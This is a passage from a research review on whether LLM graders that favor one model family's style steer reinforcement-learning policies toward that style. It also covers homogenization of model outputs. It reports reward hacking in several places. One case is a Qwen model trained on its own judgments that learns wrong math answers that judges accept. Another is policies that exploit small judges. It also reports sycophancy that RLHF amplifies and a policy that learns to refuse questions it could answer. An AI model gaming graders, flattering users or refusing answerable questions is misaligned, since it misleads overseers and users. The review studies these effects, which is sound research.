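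The leaderboards also use different questions, which could easily change a model's rank by a place or two. And Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT conversations collected before that version of GPT-4 existed, so its relationship to the judge is more like the within-family cases in the experiments, where leakage was lowest, than like that of a student scored by its own teacher.

The most relevant later test found no leakage, but its design could have missed it. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) used examples written by Claude Sonnet 5 to train two small models to coach dental hygiene students. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then scored the models on seven criteria. If Claude Sonnet 5.5 favored models trained on text from another Claude model, the scores it gave should have risen relative to GPT's as the number of training examples grew from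 1,000 to 3,800.

That happened clearly in 3 of the 14 comparisons, and the opposite happened in 6. No criterion changed as predicted for both students. On correctness, for instance, the difference between Claude's and GPT's scores grew by 0.109 for the Qwen student and shrank by 0.053 for the Granite student, on a scale from 0 to 1.

But every student in this test learned from Claude, and 1,000 examples may be enough to transfer most of its style. If so, Claude could have overrated all of them by the same amount, and the bias would not have shown up in the comparison. DeShong and colleagues also call GPT-6.1 Sol an imperfect control because it was an outlier on several criteria. A better replication would train matched students on text from a second teacher, as Li and colleagues did.

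Some evaluators now try to prevent leakage by separating the models involved. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) uses one judge to supervise training and another to evaluate the result, though it acknowledges that this doesn't remove overlap in pretraining data. *CoEval* (2026) requires every judge to come from a different company than the model it scores. This stops judges from scoring models in their own family, but GPT-4o could still judge a Qwen student trained on GPT-4o's answers. To rule that out, evaluators would need to know which model's answers the student was trained on.

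## Does reinforcement learning move a policy toward the favored style?

A student model can pick up its teacher's style from training on a few dozen of the teacher's answers. In reinforcement learning, the policy is trained on scores of its own answers and not on the favored text. The scores are a weaker signal of the style, and in the leakage experiments, DPO on a judge's choices produced much less leakage than training on the judge's answers. Premise 2, that training moves the policy toward the favored style, therefore needs separate evidence.

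### The policy that training aims for

When the goal is the average reward R minus β times the KL divergence, one policy is best:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any policy π, the objective equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). A KL divergence can't be negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so no policy can achieve a higher objective value than π*.

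Now suppose the grader adds a bonus for sounding like a model m from its favored family:

R = Q + λΔs_m

Q is the quality of the answer, Δs_m is how typical the text is of m compared with a panel of other models, and λ is the size of the bonus. The best policy becomes

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(Q / β) × exp(λΔs_m / β)

Δs_m is a difference between two log-likelihoods per byte, so the last factor is a ratio of probabilities raised to a power:

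exp(λΔs_m / β) = [P_m(y | x) / P_panel(y | x)]^(λ / (β × bytes(y)))

P_panel is the probability corresponding to the panel's median. Training therefore multiplies each answer's probability by a power of its relative likelihood under m. Among answers of equal quality, those that m is unusually likely to write become more common.

Here is an invented example. A policy has two equally good answers to a question, and the reference model is equally likely to give either. One answer is more typical of m by 0.1 per byte, and λ is 1, so its reward is higher by 0.1:

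| β | Odds for the favored style | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 0.05 | 7 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.02 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% |

A 0.1-point difference could determine the style of nearly every answer, even though it would look negligible on a scale where good and bad answers differ by several points.

Such a small bonus can do this because per-byte differences add up over the length of the text. For a 400-byte answer with β = 0.05, the power in the formula is only 1/20, but a difference of 0.1 per byte comes to 40 units of log-likelihood. A twentieth of that is 2, which gives a factor of e², or about 7.

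Lowering β doesn't make style more important relative to quality, because it sharpens both preferences equally. If the plainer answer in the example were better by 0.3, it would win by 55 to 1 at β = 0.05 and by about 22,000 to 1 at β = 0.02. Style decides the outcome when the policy has several answers of nearly equal quality, which is common for open-ended requests and less common for hard math problems.

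### Why a correlation of 0.1 doesn't give the size of the bonus

The correlations that Fein and colleagues measured, about 0.1 on average, can't be used as λ in this formula. λ is the extra reward for each unit of typicality at equal quality, so it depends on the reward model's scale. Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by 10 would make λ ten times as large but leave the correlation unchanged.

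Suppose the rewards from two reward models both have a correlation of 0.1 with Δs_m, but their standard deviations are 2 and 0.2. Suppose also that quality is unrelated to typicality. An answer that is one standard deviation more typical then gets 0.2 more reward from the first model and 0.02 more from the second. At β = 0.05, the first bonus makes the answer 55 times as likely, and the second makes it 1.5 times as likely.

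The correlation also comes from the wrong set of answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive how much any measurable feature g of the answers changes under the best policy. Written with β as the weight on the KL penalty (they use its inverse), their result is

change in the average of g = Cov(g, exp(R / β)) / average of exp(R / β)

The covariance and the average on the right are over the reference policy's answers to a single prompt. With Δs_m as the feature, the policy moves toward m if its higher-reward answers to a prompt tend to be more typical of m. The pooled correlations from Fein and colleagues don't measure this relationship within a prompt.

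The covariance in the formula doesn't depend on why typical answers get more reward. If a policy's better answers happen to resemble m's, training will move it toward m even when λ is zero. A drift toward a family's style would then support premise 2 but not premise 3, which requires that the extra reward reflect no gain in quality.

A correlation measured within each prompt would be more informative. If typicality and reward followed a joint normal distribution across the policy's answers, then each time training raised reward by one standard deviation, typicality would rise by ρ standard deviations, where ρ is the correlation. With ρ = 0.1, raising reward by three standard deviations would make the policy more typical of m by 0.3 standard deviations. With ρ = 0.37, the highest value that Fein and colleagues found, the shift would be 1.1 standard deviations, which would probably be noticeable.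 Real rewards needn't follow a normal distribution, though, and Shapira and colleagues point out that rare answers with extremely high rewards can reverse the direction of drift under strong optimization.

Many developers now use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which rescales rewards within a group of answers. For each prompt, the policy writes several answers, often eight. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four answers score 8 and four score 2, their rescaled rewards are +1 and −1. If all eight are equally good, but four score 7.1 and the others 7.0 because of their style, the rescaled rewards are also +1 and −1. GRPO can therefore give a tiny style bonus as much weight in training as a large difference in reward when nothing else separates the answers.

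### How earlier distillation helps

If the policy almost never uses the favored style, the style will stay rare even if reinforcement learning multiplies its probability by a large factor. Earlier distillation can prevent this by making the style common.

The next table applies the multipliers from the earlier example, 7 and 148, to three invented policies. The last column shows how often a group of eight answers would contain both styles, so that the grader could compare them:

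| Share of answers in the favored style at the start | After training, β = 0.05 | After training, β = 0.02 | Groups with both styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 13% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 76% | 98% | 94% |
| 95% | 99.3% | over 99.9% | 34% |

The first policy would rarely get useful feedback about the style, so it might not reach even these modest shares in a real training run. The second has learned some of the style from a teacher and could learn the rest through reinforcement learning, while the third has little left to learn.

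Shapira and colleagues give a general version of this pattern. For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, the change is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that have the feature at the start. It is close to zero when the feature is very rare or very common. A heavily distilled policy may therefore end training with the strongest favored style, even though it barely drifted during training.

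Best-of-N selection can amplify a style less than reinforcement learning can. It multiplies an answer's probability by N × U^(N−1), where U is the fraction of the policy's answers that score no higher. With N = 16, an answer at the 90th percentile becomes about 3.3 times as likely, and the best answer at most 16 times as likely. Repeated reinforcement learning updates have no such limit, so a style that hardly appears in best-of-16 answers could still come to dominate a trained policy.

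### No direct test so far

A direct test would train policies from the same starting point against graders that favor different styles, and measure at intervals during training how typical each policy's answers are of several named model families. No one appears to have published such a test, and Fein and colleagues didn't train any policies.

The closest measurement is in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026), which followed two open 7-billion-parameter model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the base model through supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. The models wrote short stories at each stage. Stories from the trained OLMo-2 models were 7% to 9% less surprising per token to a model from the other family than the base model's stories were, and stories from the trained Zephyr models were 24% to 25% less surprising.

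Both families' writing became more predictable to an outside model. They could have moved toward the other family's style, or equally toward ordinary, fluent prose that every model predicts well. We can't tell which without a panel of other models whose scores could be subtracted. The first training stage also involved copying text, so the totals don't isolate the effect of preferences. When the same models acted as judges, training changed their preference for predictable stories by less than one percentage point, but made them more sensitive to the stories' length and order.

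A policy's style can change even when its grader has no style preference. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyzes this in a simplified classification task. Suppose four words are equally acceptable as the correct label and equally likely. The policy chooses one and gets a reward. The update raises that word's style component by three-quarters of a unit and lowers the other three by a quarter each. Averaged over the four possible choices, the change is zero, but in any single run the policy becomes more likely to choose the rewarded word again. Later updates start from this imbalance and don't necessarily cancel it. Using more samples per update reduces this noise but doesn't eliminate it.

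A direct test would therefore need several runs per grader, to see whether the policies keep drifting in the same direction.

### Formatting passes from grader to policy

The evidence is much better for formatting than for other parts of style. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) deliberately biased several reward models and then trained policies against them. They took preference pairs from UltraFeedback, removed the samples with bold text or lists, and trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B on the rest. They then trained others with a small number of added pairs, in which the preferred answer had the formatting and the rejected one was the same answer without it.

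To measure the bias, they used 200 test pairs per format that also differed only in formatting. An unbiased reward model would choose the formatted answer half the time:

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Chose bold | Chose lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.7% favoring bold | 88.0% | not tested |
| 0.7% favoring lists | not tested | 77.5% |
| 0.7% favoring bold and 1.4% favoring lists | 83.0% | 80.0% |

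A reward model can therefore develop a strong bias toward a format from a few hundred pairs. If one model family's answers use that format more often and also win more comparisons, ordinary preference data could create a similar bias without anyone intending it.

In the first policy experiment, the chat version of Llama-3-8B wrote five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts. A reward model picked the best and worst answers to each prompt, and Zhang and colleagues trained the policy on those pairs with DPO. They did this with four reward models: one without added pairs, one biased toward bold, one toward lists, and one toward both. All four policies used more bold and more lists than the starting model. Training with the reward model biased toward bold led to more bold than training with the one without added pairs, and training with the one biased toward both formats increased both.

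Premise 2 requires this kind of comparison, with the same starting policy and prompts but a different grader. The policy trained with the reward model without added pairs still wrote more lists, even though that reward model was almost neutral about them when the content was identical, choosing them 51% of the time. The added lists may have accompanied longer or better answers, as the covariance formula allows.

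A second experiment compared training methods, starting from a version of Llama-3-8B that used less formatting. In offline DPO, the policy wrote all its answers before training, while in iterative DPO it trained in three rounds of 20,000 prompts and wrote new answers for each round. After one round, the iterative policy used about as much formatting as the offline policy did after 60,000 prompts, and it used more in later rounds. PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, also produced more formatting than offline DPO.

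Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to training on fresh answers from the policy. Once the policy starts to write more lists, the next batch contains more lists for the reward model to favor. Iterative DPO also replaced the reference model after each round, so the penalty kept the policy close to its latest version rather than the original one.

Reinforcement learning can move a policy toward lists and bold text more easily than toward a model family's phrasing. A typical chat model already uses lists and bold text often, and adding a single list makes an answer visibly different from one without it. Phrasing consists of hundreds of small choices, and these will be similar across most of a policy's answers to the same prompt, so the grader has fewer differences to compare.

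Still, formatting helps distinguish model families. Zhang and colleagues note that Gemma models use more emojis than Llama and Mistral models. They also ranked eight models twice, once with an ordinary reward model and once with one trained to disregard bold and lists. In the second ranking, all four Llama models fell by one to three places, and the other four models, including two Claude models, rose by one to four. This small sample suggests that some of the apparent preference for a model family is a preference for its formatting. A policy could copy that formatting without otherwise sounding like the family.

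### Reward gaps predict the direction

An experiment on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, also supports the covariance formula. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a hint that the user believed a wrong answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored all 128 with public reward models. On 30% to 40% of the prompts, the answers that endorsed the mistake got a higher average reward.

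They then split the prompts by whether agreeing answers had the higher average reward, and applied best-of-N selection to answers from a different model. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement was rewarded more on average, and less sycophantic on the rest. The average rewards, measured before any optimization, thus predicted the direction of the change even for a model that hadn't written the measured answers.

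The same method would work for style. Researchers could rewrite one set of answers in two families' styles, measure the reward gap for each prompt, and check whether it predicts which way a policy moves. Averages over all prompts could be misleading. The reward models favored corrections on most prompts, so an average could have hidden that they favored agreement on the rest. A correlation near zero, like those Fein and colleagues found for Gemma-3-12B, could also result from a reward model scoring a style higher on some prompts and lower on others.

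There is less evidence about trained policies. One model was more sycophantic after PPO training than before it, but this comparison doesn't show that the reward gap caused the difference. Sycophancy also mostly concerns an answer's content, such as whether it endorses a false claim, whereas a model family's style can stay the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

### What policies learn from scores alone

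Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied which parts of a judge's preferences carry over to a policy's answers to new questions. In 814 training runs, they used GRPO to teach Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected one 0, and an admission of ignorance 0.5. Each run trained the policy on 750 questions and tested it on about 750 others.

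Judgments about individual answers hardly carried over to new questions. When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the policy memorized that answer for that question. On training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the policy trained on its rewards 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, compared with 3 points on new questions.

Judgments about a whole kind of question carried over strongly to the policy. The training set had twelve correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire, and a strict Qwen judge rejected eleven of them. On questions outside the training set, the Llama policy then refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known before training. It hadn't forgotten them, because when Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of those it had refused.

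A family's style is more like the second case, because it doesn't depend on the particular question. Yue and Vance give the same reason for their finding that the form of an answer also carries over to new questions. In all eight runs that tested this, rewarding long answers led to longer answers to new questions. With a judge from the OLMo family, Llama began to answer one set of questions in full sentences, at twice the previous length.

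That last result is close to an example of a policy learning a model family's style from its judge. However, Yue and Vance didn't measure whether the sentences resembled OLMo's writing, and many judges may prefer full sentences to bare names. Llama also correctly answered a third of the questions it used to get wrong. A style change caused by a grader can therefore come with better content, which counts against premise 3 in this case.

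The policies sometimes went further than their judges. Llama refused to name 62% to 95% of the former-state capitals that its judge would have accepted. The judges were only somewhat doubtful about such questions, but the policy learned to refuse them almost as a rule. If style works the same way, a grader's mild preference for a model family's phrasing could become a fixed habit in the policy, even though a correlation of 0.1 would give little reason to expect it.

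Kim and Choi provide the cleanest evidence of cause. In their experiments, judges passed on a liking for an animal through the scores they gave to lists of numbers or syllables. Kim and Choi trained policies in pairs from the same starting weights, with judges that differed only in their favorite animal. In two of their experiments, they then removed just the part of the reward on which the two judges disagreed, and the transfer disappeared. Across the experiments, that part made up only 0.4% to 4% of the judges' total effect on training.

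The hidden preference showed up in surface features of the text. Judges scoring syllables favored strings that shared letters with their animal's name, and judges scoring numbers favored larger or smaller numbers. This supports the idea that a slight bias toward surface features can change a policy even when there are much stronger influences. Kim and Choi later used the same approach with judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and found that the policy's answers could take on these traits too.

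The paired design also matters for future tests of style. In most experiments, both policies in a pair moved in the same direction, whichever animal their judge favored, and differed only in how far they moved. Measured as a standard deviation, this shared movement was 1.4 to 8.5 times as large as the effect of the judge's preference. A researcher who looked at only one policy from each pair could easily have mistaken a change that training causes anyway for an effect of the judge's preference.

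### Gains that do not depend on one family's judge

If a policy raised its reward by copying one family's style, judges from other families should be less impressed. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, provides a partial check. Qwen3-4B answered grade-school math problems in a format that suppressed its reasoning, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and trained on those judgments with DPO. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its true accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou then had other models judge the wrong answers:

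| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |

This was clear reward hacking, but most of it wasn't specific to Qwen, since the judges from other families also accepted more wrong answers after training. The newly convincing answers were shorter on average and neatly structured, with errors in the arithmetic. Zhou concludes that the policy had learned to make more plausible mistakes and wasn't exploiting surface features. When the policy was rewarded for correct final answers instead of the judge's approval, the judge's scores didn't become inflated.

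The table doesn't rule out a family effect. Acceptance rose by 20 to 26 points among the Qwen judges, by 15 for Gemma and by 9 for Llama. But Gemma already accepted 76% of the wrong answers before training, so its rate could have risen by at most 24 points. Only Llama's smaller increase looks like resistance from an unrelated judge, and it could as easily result from better arithmetic or stricter standards as from a different style preference. Short math answers also leave little room for style to affect a judge's decision.

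Other gains do disappear with a different judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained against small Qwen3-1.7B judges eventually earned very high scores from those judges. The paper used gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model from OpenAI, as the standard of quality. The policy's score from gpt-oss-120b fell to a very low level when the training judge gave its verdict without reasoning first, and declined less when the judge did reason first.

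If a policy's gains appear in only one judge's scores, the policy may have copied a style that judge favors, or it may have learned to produce nonsense that a small judge rates highly and a large one does not. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing judges of similar ability from different model families and checking whether the policy's text had become more typical of the training judge's family.

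### Reward models from another lineage

The PPO experiments in RewardBench 2 measured average performance on nine real tasks. Malik and colleagues trained policies against 17 reward models with β = 0.05, the middle value in the earlier example, always starting from Tulu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning. The starting policy scored 54.1, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data scored 60.3.

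Most reward models that came from the same starting model as the policy did well. Those with at least moderate benchmark scores, between 49.8 and 68.5, produced policies that performed about as well as the DPO version, and the best policy beat it. But performance dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different starting model. Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores hardly improved the policy. Malik and colleagues repeated these runs with β = 0.0325 and found the same gap.

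"Different lineage" here means only different post-training of the same pretrained model. The mismatched reward models started from Meta's chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, and the policy started from the Allen Institute's fine-tuned version. Malik and colleagues used only reward models that shared the policy's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. The experiment therefore doesn't compare Llama with other model families, such as Qwen or Gemma.

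Malik and colleagues also used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers from the starting policy. In this setting, a reward model's benchmark score predicted task performance well, with a correlation of 0.87. The mismatched reward models could pick good answers from the starting policy but still failed to improve it through reinforcement learning, so the trouble began once training changed the policy's answers.

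Fein and colleagues suggest that style sensitivity may explain part of the advantage of matched reward models. Under the theory, this could happen because a reward model that favors the policy's existing style gives every answer to a prompt about the same bonus. A constant bonus doesn't affect training, since only differences between answers matter, so training can focus on quality. A reward model that favors a different style rewards the policy for changing its style, and that change may use up much of the movement that the KL penalty allows.

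In that case, the matched policy would have an inflated reward without having hacked anything during training. This would matter when comparing rewards between policies, but it wouldn't show up as poor performance on tasks.

A simpler explanation is that reward models make more mistakes on unfamiliar text. Performance also dropped when a reward model was trained only on the Skywork preference data while PPO used prompts from the Tulu data, although changing the starting model had the largest effect. A difference in prompts has no obvious connection to a model family's style, but it would make the reward model less reliable on the answers it had to score. That unreliability could also explain the results with mismatched starting models.

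Malik and colleagues didn't measure style, and their tasks mostly test whether a policy can do something correctly, so a policy's style could have changed completely without affecting its score. These runs could still be used to test the style explanation. If it is right, policies trained against the mismatched reward models should have become more typical of Meta's chat model than policies trained against the matched ones, with the largest shifts where task performance suffered most. If the two groups didn't differ in style, unfamiliar text would be the better explanation.

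## Are language models' outputs becoming alike?

If many models had raised their reward by copying one favored model family, their outputs should have become more alike. Several studies find that chat models give similar answers, which researchers call homogenization. But the term covers three patterns: one model repeats itself when asked the same question again, different models give similar answers to the same question, and several models move toward the style of one family.

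Only movement toward the style of one model family would be specific evidence that models imitate a favored style. A model's outputs can be repetitive in a style that no other model shares, and two models can produce similar outputs because they were trained on the same books.

### The Artificial Hivemind

The best-known study, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), measured how much models repeat themselves and resemble one another, but not whether they are becoming more alike. Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots. They chose 100 of these, such as "Write a metaphor about time", and had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times. The main results cover 25 of the models.

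Jiang and colleagues compared answers with an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if, treated as vectors, they point in the same direction. It was usually between 0.1 and 0.2 for answers to unrelated prompts. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to one prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The paper gives these figures as 71% to 82%, but they don't measure the percentage of words or ideas that the models shared.

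Some of the overlap was word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to advertise iPhone cases, and two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a social media page.

Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers, then scored the answers with six reward models and four LLM judges. The models' scores followed the average human rating less closely when the answers were of similar quality or when people disagreed about them. Even small score differences between equally good answers can steer a policy during training.

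However, part of this drop would occur even if the graders were equally accurate throughout. Correlations shrink when all the answers have similar ratings, because there is less variation to predict. Disagreement between people also makes average ratings more similar, since the averages end up close to the middle when people spread their ratings across a five-point scale.

### How similar are different ideas?

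Jiang and colleagues reported that when the 25 models wrote metaphors about time, the answers formed just two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) showed in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this description is wrong. The clusters appeared in a plot that reduced the answers' embeddings to two dimensions. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own data, such plots kept only 25% to 41% of the variation.

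Schaeffer and colleagues also reanalyzed 2,150 of the original study's answers, from 43 models. Depending on the method, the full embeddings formed between 4 and 44 clusters. A language model then read each answer and recorded what the answer compared time to. A river appeared in 90.2% of the answers, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%. The answers therefore had one dominant idea and many rare ones. They were still very repetitive, but time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics the researchers tried. A later version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes two prominent regions in the plot instead.

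Their second objection affects all the similarity scores. Answers to unrelated prompts are a poor baseline, because any two sensible answers to the same prompt share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as one calling time a river and one calling it a thief. They identified different ideas in two ways, by clustering the embeddings and by having a language model label the text:

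| Pairs of answers to the same prompt | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs from one model, in the original study | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, according to clustering | 61% | 32% |
| Different ideas, according to labels | 54% | 20% |

Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas pass the 0.8 threshold. The original pairs pass it 1.9 to 3.1 times as often, but each of those pairs came from a single model, while the pairs with different ideas came from the pooled answers of 43 models. This excess is therefore better evidence that individual models repeat themselves than that different models resemble each other. The typical pair with different ideas scored 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the lowest averages between models in the original study.

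Jiang and colleagues also measured similarity between models by taking the 50 most similar answers to a prompt and counting how many of the 25 models they came from. The average was about 8. The count would be 1 if every model had its own distinct answers, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that it would be about 22 if the models were indistinguishable. The result is closer to what distinct models would produce, though it is unclear what the count would be for 25 different people.

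Rewording the prompt can also make a model's answers more varied. Jiang and colleagues had concluded that developers need to fix the problem in training, after a sampling method meant to increase variety made little difference. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the prompts in five ways, for example by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five made the answers' embeddings more varied. With the strongest rewordings, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of different ideas didn't rise significantly, and Schaeffer and colleagues didn't test whether the answers were as good.

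### Comparing models with people

Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers as a baseline, but gave up because they suspected most submissions came from language models. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, used answers that volunteers had already written for OpenAssistant, a public chat dataset. They chose 390 prompts in 13 languages, most with at least three human answers, and had 23 open models answer each prompt 50 times.

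| Two answers to the same prompt from | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model | 0.857 |
| Different models | 0.750 |
| Different people | 0.657 |

The second and third rows are the fairer comparison, because the first sets one author against several. Different models' answers were more alike than different people's in every language except Basque, where the human answers were more alike. The overall difference was 0.093. A shared prompt therefore doesn't explain all the similarity between models, but this difference is less than half the gap between one model's repeated answers and different people's.

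The models' answers were also about four times as long as the volunteers'. When Davey and colleagues shortened every answer to 500 characters, the gap between one model's answers and different people's stayed almost the same. They also found this gap with other embedding models and with a measure of overlapping character sequences, but they used only one embedding model for the comparison they reported between different models.

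Answer quality may explain part of the difference. The gap between a model and people tended to be larger in languages the model translated into better, and two competent answers may be more alike than a competent answer and a hasty one. The smallest models sometimes looked diverse in languages other than English only because their answers were incoherent.

### Shared ideas, distinct styles

If two models both write that time is a river, but one opens with "Certainly!" and the other adds a header, embedding similarity barely reflects the difference. In Schaeffer and colleagues' analysis, answers to unrelated prompts had an average similarity of 0.111 when they came from the same model and 0.109 when they came from different models. If the measure were sensitive to a model's style, the same-model average should have been clearly higher.

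*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared embedding similarity with people's ratings of how similar two answers were. The correlation was 0.42 for similarity in meaning but only 0.14 for similarity in form, which wasn't significant. The paper also measured 25 features of answers from 18 models. In 8% of pairs of answers from the same model, one answer used headers and the other didn't, compared with 40% of pairs from different models. For stock openings, the figures were 7% and 32%.

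Classifiers can use such habits to identify a model from its text. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained one on 10,000 answers each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. On new answers it picked the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. They then trained classifiers on altered versions of the text:

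| What the classifier saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Paraphrases by another model | 91.4% |
| The words in random order | 88.9% |
| Only the layout, such as lists and bold text | 73.1% |
| One-paragraph summaries by another model | 58.1% |

Word choice alone or layout alone is therefore enough to identify the model behind most answers. The summaries suggest that the models also differ in content, since summarizing an answer in one paragraph removes most of its style.

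Models can become more alike while a classifier still tells their answers apart with high accuracy, because it can combine many small differences. Suppose two models differ in 400 independent habits, each of which appears in 60% of one model's answers and 40% of the other's. Counting the habits in an answer identifies its author almost every time. If the difference in each habit then halves, to 55% and 45%, the method is still right about 98% of the time.

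Newer models also keep habits of their own when they try to write like someone else. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) asked six models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus, to imitate 100 people who had written product reviews. When they compared the reviews using an embedding model designed to capture authorship, most models' reviews formed clusters largely separate from those of the people they were imitating. Gemini 3 Pro came closest, but it copied many sentences and phrases from the sample reviews. The separation from people could result from a style that all the models share. However, Gupta and Ishihara also trained classifiers that could tell the sources apart, which is better evidence that the models have distinct styles.

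Numerical forecasts are a useful contrast because they have no style. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These correlations may overstate how similar the models' reasoning is, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two models that always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any knowledge about the questions.

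### Have models moved toward one family?

*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. It grouped the models by release date and measured the distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between answers from different developers' models. On a creativity test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the 100 prompts from *Artificial Hivemind*, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

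Qiu and colleagues also found that embeddings of different models' answers became more similar, but many other features did not. They compared releases from 2024 and 2026 in five open families, Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, GLM and Granite:

| Feature | Change in the distance between models |
|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole answer | −10% |
| Use of lists | −40% |
| Matching content, sentence by sentence | +10% |
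| Richness of vocabulary | +78% |
| Stock openings | +85% |
| Stock closings | +169% |

Of the 21 features that changed significantly, 14 became more different between models, though most features became more consistent within each model. If all five families had been copying one favored style, their openings, closings and vocabulary should have become more alike. The convergence in lists fits reward hacking better, since Zhang and colleagues showed that training with biased reward models can make policies use more lists. But the models differed in size and design between years, so the cause of these trends is uncertain.

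Even a clear fall in average distance wouldn't show movement toward one family. Here is an invented example with models A and B and a favored model G:

| | A to G | B to G | A to B | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| If A and B copy G | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| If all three write more ordinary prose | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The last two rows have the same average, but only the first of the two has a model at the center. Researchers would need to measure distances to each named family over time to tell these cases apart.

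Two studies, each looking at a single point in time, hint that some models' outputs are closer than others to those of models in general. Jiang and colleagues noticed that GPT models and Qwen's commercial models tended to resemble models outside their own families more than other models did. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers to identify which model wrote a text, leaving one model out of the training data, and then had them assign that model's text to one of the others. When Grok was left out, the classifier labeled 82.8% of its answers as ChatGPT's. Claude's and Gemini's answers also mostly got that label when those models were left out.

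These results are consistent with other models imitating GPT, but they don't show which models' styles changed. When Sun and colleagues removed ChatGPT from the classifier's options, it assigned 55.9% of ChatGPT's answers to Phi-4, a Microsoft model trained on a lot of synthetic text. GPT-4o came out months before Phi-4, so it can't have learned its style from Phi-4. The classifier also had to choose one of five models, so it would choose the most similar one even if none were very similar.

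### Rival causes

Models could become alike for at least four reasons, which predict different patterns:

| Cause | When similarity should appear | Does it favor one family's style? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared pretraining text | In the base models | No, unless much of the text came from one family |
| Synthetic data | After training on another model's answers | Yes, the teacher's |
| Human preference for typical answers | During preference training | No |
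| Shared graders | During preference training and reinforcement learning | Only if the graders favor one |

*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) provides the best evidence that shared pretraining text contributes to the similarity. It tested three base models, which had no post-training, by having them complete metaphors. With a plain prompt, the metaphors varied. When the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help.", as a chatbot's answer might, each model strongly favored certain metaphors. Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87% of its metaphors for time, while OLMo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76% of theirs. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge.

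Fortier and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama's base model on about 1,000 examples, including one metaphor for each of five topics. If the metaphor was already the model's favorite, it appeared in 48% to 92% of later answers on that topic. If it was an unlikely comparison with food, such as time with a sandwich, the model didn't learn it. In a separate test with metaphors about time, the model needed five to seven copies of an unlikely metaphor to learn it. Fine-tuning seems to add new ideas less easily than it brings out those the base model already favors.

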